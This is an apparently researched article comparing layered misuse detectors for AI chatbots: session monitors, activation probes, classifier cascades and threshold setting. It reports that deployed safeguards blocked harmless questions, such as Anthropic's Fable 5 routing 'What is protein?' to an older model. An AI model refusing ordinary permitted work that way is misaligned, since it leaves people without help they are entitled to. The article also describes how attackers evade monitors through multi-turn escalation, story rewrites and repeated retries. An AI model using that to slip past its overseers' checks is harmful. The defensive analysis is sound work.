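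CRA-Net scored 0.993 on the same test. Much of that came from memorising the generator's stock phrases, and its score fell to 0.829 when a language model paraphrased the templates. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 both before and after paraphrasing. Neither version performed well on types of attack missing from its training data. When trained on two types and tested on the third, the original scored 0.447 on split-up requests and 0.000 on accumulated facts. The score of 0.000 means it ranked every harmful session below every harmless one.

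They also tested CRA-Net, without retraining it, on 972 three-turn conversations from outside the generator. These were 750 escalating attacks from CoSafe, a research dataset, and 222 harmless chats that people had shared publicly. CRA-Net scored 0.919, but the threshold they had set on synthetic data caught only 20.7% of the attacks, at a false positive rate of 1.8%. Lowering it to catch 90% raised the false positive rate to 16.2%. If one session in a thousand is harmful, that is about 180 false flags for each harmful session caught.

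The false-alarm rate is also very sensitive to the threshold. On an expanded set of five kinds of attack, the more stable version of the network flagged all of 1,000 harmless public chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492, so all their scores fell within a band 0.016 wide. The paper sensibly recommends setting the threshold on harmless traffic, but an application whose users talk a little differently from the sample could still have many harmless chats flagged.

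### Try the existing guard model on the full transcript first

Given the whole transcript of each of the same 972 conversations, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. Both were small versions, with roughly 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and neither had been trained on any of CRA's training data. On the five-kind synthetic test, both scored above 0.99.

So a guard model that a company already runs may do the new detector's job if the application sends it the full conversation instead of the latest message. Whether this works depends on the guard, as the gap between 0.695 and 0.997 shows, and the synthetic test would not have revealed that gap. Qwen3Guard's score may be too high, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different sources and differed in more than harmfulness. The same table also lists a 100% false positive rate for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall.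 That is impossible with an AUROC of 0.997, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the tests didn't compare the monitor with an ordinary guard model reading one message at a time. They therefore don't show how many of these sessions a normal stack would have missed, the figure that decided the shop's case in the worked example.

A team can fill that gap with its own data by running its current guard on a few hundred finished sessions, including known incidents and some staged attacks. It would run the guard twice, first on single messages and then on whole transcripts. It can then test a new detector on the harmful sessions that still get through. If few do, the team needs a configuration change rather than a new component.

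A guard that rereads the whole transcript after every turn processes 36 turns' worth of text instead of 8 in an eight-turn session, and 528 instead of 32 in a 32-turn one. CRA's reference code also recomputes its signals over the whole history. On a laptop-class processor, this took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn session and 407 in a 32-turn one. The network itself needs only 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the time goes to preparing its inputs. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to read an eight-turn transcript.

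Mishra and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge whole transcripts, and it scored 1.000 on the synthetic sessions. They rule it out for live use because it costs about $0.0003 per session, takes one to three seconds and sends the text to another company. The cost looks manageable, at about $300 per million sessions. The delay and the privacy problem are harder to dismiss, though running the judge after the reply is sent avoids the delay.

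A detector with its own signals still has two advantages. It can show a reviewer which signal rose, and it can in principle use information that isn't in the text. That information could help catch the shop's customer who cancels order after order. CRA as tested would probably give that session a low score, because the topic doesn't drift, the model never refuses and the replies disclose little. The authors propose treating tool calls as turns and tracking which records an agent touches, but they haven't tested this.

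Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, tested a detector that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls from past runs. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 on their own benchmark of healthcare and procurement agents. Such a detector would catch a cancellation that skipped the usual lookup, but it might miss six cancellations in a row if each followed the normal order.

### One event per turn, in the same log

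In the proposed integration, the session monitor receives the same user messages and model replies as the existing filters, which stay unchanged. After each turn, it writes one structured event to the log that already holds the moderation verdicts. The event contains the CRA score, the signals that contributed most, and an identifier for the version of the policy in force. In the paper's sample record, a session scores 0.61, of which drift contributes 0.28, accumulated information 0.22 and softening refusals 0.11. The record also includes a note that drift has been rising since turn 4.

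If both kinds of check record the same session identifier in a shared log, a team can count the sessions that both flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged, and use those counts in place of the shop's invented overlap figures. The version identifier also matters, because scores from before and after a change of weights aren't comparable.

Mishra and colleagues say that an application can combine the session score with existing allow and deny decisions, but they give no rule for cases such as a session score of 0.61 on a message that passed every other check. They call their deployment patterns "architectural sketches" and hypotheses to test, not validated case studies. They have measured false positives on public chat data but not yet on company logs, agents' tool records or classroom conversations.

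### Weak behavioural signals in computer security

Computer security teams have used behavioural detectors for much longer, and a recent simulation shows more clearly what happens when such detectors are added to other checks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, that produced 415,040 log events a day from 35 sources. Canale injected 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them, and ran the core comparison on ten simulated periods of 36 hours. Each detector spent the first 12 hours learning what was normal, and Canale scored only what followed.

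The behavioural detector learned the habits of each person, device and service, and flagged unusual volumes and combinations it had never seen. It found 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, a number analysts could realistically read, it found 7%. Under the same limit, fixed patterns found almost nothing.

Canale then fed the behavioural signals and a set of correlation rules into a running risk score for each person or machine. A signal with strength s adds evidence w, and the risk r becomes 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so several weak signals about the same person build on each other. Importantly, Canale discounts common signals by setting w = s / (1 + f/10), where f is how often the rule fires per day. A signal of strength 0.9 from a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.82, and two of them take the risk to 0.97. If the rule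 fires 100 times a day, the weight is 0.08, and two signals take the risk to only 0.16. The risk halves every six hours.

| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural detector alone | 317 | 56% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions for normal activity | 62 | 60% |
| Signals combined, no discount for common ones | 290 | 62% |
| Signals combined, with the discount | 30 | 62% |
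| The same, with the exceptions added | 11 | 63% |
| Risk also spread to linked people and machines, with the exceptions | 19 | 71% |

The discount alone cut false alarms by about 90% without losing attacks. Within the limit of ten false alarms a day, adding up the raw scores found 2% of attacks, combining the signals without the discount found 10%, and combining them with it found 49%. Combining signals is therefore not enough by itself, which is consistent with the poor result of CRA's weighted sum. A chatbot team could apply the same discount by counting how often each signal fires on harmless sessions.

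Canale acknowledges that the simulation favours this method, because every system keeps complete logs and tables link each person to their devices. Without the device table, false alarms rose by 64%. The equivalent problem for a chatbot is having no common identifier across a customer's sessions. On ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, recall for the last arrangement in the table fell from 97% to 30%. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory were harder still. The novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day, and at a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the combined systems found the known intruders only once.

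Canale also tested having a slower judge review what the detectors flag. Depending on the set-up, a language model removed about 90% of false alarms but lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detectors had found, because it closed every alert on them. The shop's example assumed that its judge would lose 10%. To reduce these losses, Canale limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and the model lost no detected attacks. In three new periods, it lost four.

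### Account-level signals at AI companies

AI companies already combine content classifiers with signals that build up over a conversation or an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes using classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to flag conversations or accounts, after which trained staff consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how the company's investigators found and banned accounts using input and output classifiers together with techniques that look for patterns across large volumes of conversations.

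These signals can also change how the model responds, without blocking anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This is close to CRA's "stricter policy" step. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions an option to disable one tool for accounts that show signs of misuse, leaving the rest of the product available.

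OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced a softer version called "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the model can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In tests built to resemble high-risk cases across several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within long single conversations, OpenAI's broader updates improved the rate by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how often replies are still unsafe. The tests also measured the model's replies, not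 a detector's errors.

A company that builds on a vendor's model may already be subject to a behavioural detector it did not install. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI counts suspicious activity against thresholds for models with high cyber capabilities, and can suspend access when traffic exceeds them. If the application sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can suspend only the flagged user, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, it can suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI says that the checks may sometimes flag legitimate security work, and that customers can appeal before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a harsher rule for GPT-5, under which a high-confidence violation blocks an identifier completely and OpenAI cannot currently unblock it. Passing a stable identifier for each user is therefore worth doing before adding any detector,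 since one abusive customer could otherwise take the shop's assistant offline for everyone.

Little public data exists on wrongly blocked accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but only 0.4% of bans were overturned. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because the bans also cover terms-of-service breaches and use from unsupported regions, and many wrongly banned users probably never appeal.

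## Anthropic: a probe inside the model joined to a separate classifier

Anthropic bans accounts after the fact, but it also runs detectors that can stop a reply while its language model, Claude, is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of adding a new kind of signal to these detectors. It describes four successive systems. The first three judge text, and the fourth adds an activation probe, which takes numbers computed inside Claude as its input.

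All four guard only against assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most applications enforce a much wider policy, so a shop should not expect error rates as low as those below.

### From two classifiers to a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which used two guard models. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply token by token and could cut it off partway. The team trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In automated tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and caused extra refusals on 0.38% of live traffic.

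In the first system, each classifier read only its own side of the conversation, but some harmful replies look innocent without the question that prompted them. The second system therefore used one "exchange classifier", which read the prompt and then used it as context to check the reply in batches as Claude wrote it. Cunningham and colleagues ran the existing input classifier on the whole exchange instead of training a new model. This worked, which fits Qwen3Guard's good result on full transcripts in the CRA tests. Compute rose by half because a larger model now had to read the replies too.

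The third system was a cascade in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one screened every exchange and sent roughly 10% on for a second check. Because a flag at this stage led only to that check and not to a refusal, the team could set a low threshold for flagging.

In the fourth system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe replaced the small classifier. Another version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the cascade as the production system and the probe as something the team was still exploring. The team seems to have added the probe to a stack that already worked.

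### How the probe produces a score

Anthropic's probe is linear. At each token, it joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one list, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, and adds up the results plus a constant:

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b,

where ψ(t) is the joined list at token t, W holds the weights and b is the constant. The result is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, 3 means about 95% and −3 means about 5%.

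The probe reuses activations the model already computes, so in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, it adds only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Raw token scores fluctuate a lot, and in a streaming system one flag is enough to end the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average logit over the latest 16 tokens. If fifteen harmless tokens score −3 and one odd token scores 20, the average is −1.6, or about a 17% probability of harm, whereas the odd token alone would signal near-certain harm. In live use the team replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires only one stored number per reply. Much shorter and much longer windows both did worse in their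 tests.

A second change addresses the training labels, which mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless. A reply that turns dangerous in its last paragraph is therefore labelled harmful from its first word. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of one half for any opening that harmful and harmless replies share. The team instead weights the error at each token by the exponential of its smoothed logit. A token with a smoothed logit of −4 then gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token at 2 in the same exchange, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still gets a heavy weight. This weighting works against the fault that *HaloGuard 2.0* found in a response guard, whose alarms tended to come before the harm began.

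The researchers compared the probe with the two external classifiers from the cascade on about 7,000 exchanges from people they had paid to attack earlier systems. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small classifier and almost as few as the larger one. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

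The probe also flagged more harmless science requests than the external classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of WildChat. Detectors with the same overall false positive rate can wrongly flag different groups of users, so a team that looked only at the overall rate would have missed this difference.

### A weighted sum instead of a vote

The probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is

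z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier),

and the system refuses if that score is too high. In the worked example, the judge's verdict simply replaced the first detector's. Here the probe's score still carries slightly more than half the weight after escalation, although the probe can't refuse anything by itself.

Suppose the final cut-off is 0 (an invented value) and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 (88% likely to be harmful). If the classifier gives −4 (2%), the weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the reply continues. If the classifier gives −1 (27%), the sum is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the reply stops. With the same cut-off, an OR rule would have stopped both replies and an AND rule would have stopped neither, because those rules don't take into account how confident each detector is.

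Unlike the shop's session and moderation scores, these two numbers can be meaningfully added because both are logits for the same question about the same exchange. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios, as in the worked example, except for a constant that can be accounted for when setting the threshold.

### Why the probe was a better partner than another classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested several pairs of detectors, each set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The probe and the larger external classifier together let through the fewest attacks, clearly fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it takes more compute.

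Their explanation is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. They ranked the attack attempts by each detector's score and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the probe and the larger classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers. All the detectors had the same training data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs and not from what they were trained to detect.

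An invented example shows why a lower correlation helps so much. Suppose two equally good detectors both produce scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 4 for harmful ones. With a cut-off that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, either detector alone misses 18% of the harmful ones. Averaging their scores reduces the misses to about 16% if the correlation between the scores is 0.9, and to about 3% if it is 0.3. Two weakly correlated detectors seldom both give the same harmless exchange an unusually high score, so the harmless averages cluster closer to 0. With a correlation of 0.3, the team can therefore lower the cut-off from 3.1 to 2.5 without adding false alarms.

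At a fixed false positive rate, none of Karne's OR pairs beat the best single monitor, but the Anthropic pair beat the better of its two detectors. This is probably partly because the Anthropic pair combined scores instead of verdicts, but the two studies also used different detectors, so the cause isn't certain.

For each pair, the researchers chose the weights that minimised successful attacks on the same test set they then reported, so every pair looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well. A bigger doubt is that the probe was also a stronger detector than the small external classifier, which may explain some of its advantage as a partner. The correlations also cover only attack attempts, so they don't show whether the probe and the classifier tend to flag the same harmless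 customers, which determines the false alarms.

### What each step bought

The table gives the results for all four systems. The first row is the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and its cost is set to 100. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand attempts |
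|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade's small classifier takes a third of a unit and sending 10% of exchanges to the larger one adds 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The fourth system's probe takes almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so the system uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much as the cascade. Most of that saving comes from the first stage, and the rest from escalating fewer exchanges. In the previous step, compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but an updated second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three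 by itself, so the cascade contributed less than the table suggests.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system requires roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 2025 system required 23.7%.

The last step also raised refusals from 360 to 500 per million exchanges. This increase is small next to the eightfold saving, and the probe may not have caused it, because the two systems guarded different Claude models. The 87% drop in refusals reported in Anthropic's summary compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is just under a third.

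The first two rows show that systems with the same refusal rate on a benchmark can have different rates on live traffic. The team had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems firmly. If the fourth system were as easy to break as the third, 198,000 attempts would uncover 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be 48%. Even if it were as easy to break as the first, that chance would be about 12%. These estimates treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't, since attackers build on what worked. The improvement from the first system to the later ones is more believable, because three later systems in a row had less than half the first system's rate.

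The attackers' conditions also changed between rows. From the third system on, the team gave them sample questions and grading rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for attacks that worked across many questions, which probably made the later tests harder to pass. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on most questions in a field) against the fourth system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks against the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

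### A month of verdicts with no effect

Before relying on the fourth system, Anthropic ran it in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the classifier cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. With these figures, a team can adjust the probe's threshold and estimate the running cost and the number of blocked users before the system blocks anyone.

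The 500 refusals don't give an exact false positive rate, because the paper's 0.05% includes every refusal, right or wrong. Anthropic's summary describes the same figure as refusals of harmless queries. Most of the 500 refused queries probably were harmless, since real requests for help with weapons are rare, but people would have to read a sample to confirm that.

Shadow mode also can't measure recall, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks and nobody knows which exchanges the system wrongly cleared. The evidence on recall came from the paid attackers. Shadow mode doesn't test the step that stops a reply either. During the 2025 trials, Sharma and colleagues found that an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content. The classifier had worked, so a month of recorded verdicts would not have revealed the error.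 Cunningham and colleagues list faults of this kind among their main lessons and recommend end-to-end testing.

Unlike a separate classifier, the probe must be replaced whenever the model is upgraded, because it reads the activations of one particular model. A probe for Sonnet 4 won't work on Sonnet 4.5, and each new probe needs its threshold checked again. Training a probe takes fairly little data, though, as more examples stopped helping once the team had used about a quarter of its training set.

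### The same design under a wider policy

Anthropic reused the arrangement in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity work and escalates what it flags to a trained classifier. The final decision combines the verdicts of both. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer still gets an answer. On a benchmark of software exploitation, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. For an agent that can act on real systems, that delay may matter as much as the high recall.

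Fable 5 also showed that the architecture alone does little to determine the number of false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was answered by the older model instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's independent score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% as its safeguards intervened.

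After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that, for a while, the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't calculate how many programmers were inconvenienced for each attack stopped, a ratio that was 165 in the shop's example.

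The larger improvements came from redefining which content is allowed. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Switches to the older model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Some of the later reductions reflect a change of policy as well as better accuracy. For example, Fable 5.1, released in September, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its system card.

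By then, some users of a company that routes requests between AI models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks, its founder, Joseph Perla, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. These reductions can't be compared with the 0.05% from the shadow run, because they are relative figures and the shadow run covered a far narrower policy.

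## Google: a probe that hands only uncertain prompts to a language model

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested a cascade in which a probe settles most cases alone and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The probe can settle a case in either direction, whereas Anthropic's can escalate an exchange but can't refuse it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade, which is designed to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to identify because a request to break into somebody else's server can look much like a request to test one's own.

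The probe is a small neural network that reads one layer in the middle of the model, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer. The second stage is an ordinary language model that is given a fixed prompt to judge the text. In most of the tests, that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself.

### Which detector decides

The rule has two thresholds, a lower one τ1 and an upper one τ2. For a prompt with probe score s, the cascade will

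- allow the prompt if s ≤ τ1,
- follow the language model's verdict if τ1 < s < τ2,
- flag the prompt if s ≥ τ2.

If the thresholds were 0.02 and 0.90 (invented values), a prompt scoring 0.95 would be flagged even if Flash would have cleared it, and one scoring 0.01 would go through even if Flash would have flagged it. Between the thresholds, Flash's verdict is final, whether the probe's score was 0.03 or 0.89. Anthropic averages the two scores at this point, but Google's prompted model returns only a yes or a no, so there is no second score to average.

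The rule also delays replies to deferred prompts. The probe uses the model's activations, so it can't run until the model has started reading the prompt. If the prompt is then deferred, the application has to hold the reply until Flash has answered.

### Setting the thresholds

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation data, which shared no prompts with the training or test data. They gave a weight of 5 to the share of attacks missed, 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Real attacks are very rare, so the team wanted almost no flags on ordinary users but could tolerate a few on people asking about security.

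With these weights, one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is worth accepting only if it cuts missed attacks by more than ten points. For the shop in the worked example, where 0.1% of messages are harmful, that means at most about 100 false blocks per extra catch. The shop's new detector produced 165 false blocks per extra catch, so it would not be worth adding under Google's weights. The limit depends on the rate of harmful messages, and at 8% it would be only about one false block per extra catch.

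The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks got through. For the probe they eventually selected, this cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% but raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%.

A cascade needs two thresholds, and the paper gives an efficient way to find them. The method starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then sorts the prompts by probe score and, starting from the lowest, lets the probe allow them one at a time. Each step saves a call to the language model and may add or remove an error. Suppose the 900 lowest-scoring prompts include one attack that only Flash would have caught and six harmless prompts that Flash would have flagged. Letting the probe allow all 900 adds one miss and removes six false alarms.

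The same procedure runs from the highest scores down, where the probe flags prompts instead of allowing them. The two ends don't affect each other, so choosing the best stopping point at each end gives the lowest total error. This setting needs no randomness, but a team with a fixed budget for language-model calls may do slightly better by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. According to the paper, attackers can exploit that randomness by resubmitting a prompt until the random choice favours them.

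### Short prompts in training, long prompts in use

Kramár and colleagues' main engineering finding is that probes trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. They built long test prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

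| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
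| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt the average is 1.5, which looks harmful. In a 900,000-token prompt the same request leaves the average at almost exactly −1.

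An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but it has the same problem at this length. Even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens carry only about 5% of the total weight in the long prompt, and the score is about −0.7.

The team's first remedy, called MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. But a single harmless token with a high score can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One version that summed twenty such maxima missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

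The selected probe combines the two ideas by computing a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average. A single odd token rarely raises a window's average much, and text outside the window can't lower it.

In Google's tests, an older Anthropic method that takes a running average of a linear probe's scores flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. This isn't a fair test of Anthropic's current probe, and the paper lists the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation.

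Google could also have trained a probe directly on long prompts. An attention probe trained that way had a test error of 2.38%, slightly better than the selected probe's 2.64%, but training it cost 22 times as much because activations for a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Language models can also have trouble with long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the long attacks.

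### What deferral gained

The selected probe alone had a somewhat higher error than Flash but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The cascade had a lower error than either when it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash. The paper also reports a cascade of probe and Flash that had a lower test loss than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost.

The two figures probably describe different settings. The probe is almost free, so the cascade's cost relative to Flash's is roughly the share of prompts it defers. Deferring 8% would therefore cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, unless the deferred prompts were unusually short. An appendix gives the deferral rate at the 8% setting as about 3%, without explaining the difference. A team planning a budget should measure its own deferral rate.

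The cascade can beat both of its parts because they make different kinds of mistakes. Flash flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the probe and missed more known jailbreaks, while the probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when they were spread over several turns or rewritten as stories. Past the best setting, deferring more prompts increased the error because Flash then replaced verdicts the probe had got right.

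Cascades with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage did worse than cascades with Flash at every cost level. The researchers also tried eight other prompts for the language model, and none reduced both false alarms and misses.

The gain from deferral is less certain than the finding about length. The paper's 95% error bars are wide and overlap at most settings. For the probes, the bars show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 copies from different random starting points and again kept the one that did best on validation data. The cascade's curve, like Anthropic's weights, comes from settings tried directly on the test data, though the researchers consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

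Some of the test sets are also small. False alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations move in steps of 1.64 points, which suggests about 61 conversations, so the selected probe's 11.48% on that set is probably seven of them. The weighted totals are also hard to interpret. Applying the published weights once to each dataset gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, not the reported 2.04% and 2.64%. Flash has the lower total either way, but the totals don't show how many users a system would block.

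By contrast, the selected probe beat the averaging and attention probes in more than 99% of the team's statistical resamplings.

### Typing errors and unfamiliar data

Live traffic can differ from training data in ways other than length. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested how ordinary typing mistakes affect several of Google's probe types on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A probe that reads only the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. This fell to 85.4% when each message had about three small mistakes, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark.

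A typo changes the activations sharply at that token, and the effect fades within about ten tokens, so typos near the end of a message affect probes most. Probes that combine many tokens lost less than one percentage point from these typos, although the best of them lost about 3.8 points when every second word had a typo. For last-token probes, David and colleagues found a fix that takes little compute. They append a short fixed text to the user's message in a side copy of the computation that the user never sees, and the probe reads from that text. This cut the loss from 12 points to 0.6.

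Unfamiliar data reduced the probes' performance more than typos did. The team trained the probes on 29 public datasets and measured an AUROC of 0.998 on new examples from the same datasets. When they held one dataset out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, before they added any typos.

The right probe therefore depends on the application. In Google's side tests on public classification tasks, where training and test data came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any other. It might suit the shop's assistant, whose customers mostly write a sentence or two. If the shop then let customers attach long email threads, the probe could start missing most attacks, with no error and only low scores in the log. The team needs to test a detector on its own traffic, with known attacks planted in messages of realistic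 length, before adding it and again whenever the application accepts a new kind of input.

### Attackers who adapt

The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show whether a probe could stop a harmful reply partway through. It also covers only one kind of misuse. The team expects many of the findings to apply to other kinds, but hasn't tested that for misuse detection.

Its clearest weakness is against attackers who adapt to get past the detectors. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story, and counted an attempt as successful only if it passed the monitor and the model's answer was still harmful. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time, or 26% after an automated search improved the attacker's instructions.

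Simply retrying worked better than learning from failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The true figure is lower because some requests are harder than others. A per-prompt detector does not protect against repeated attempts, but a session or account monitor does because it can count the failures.

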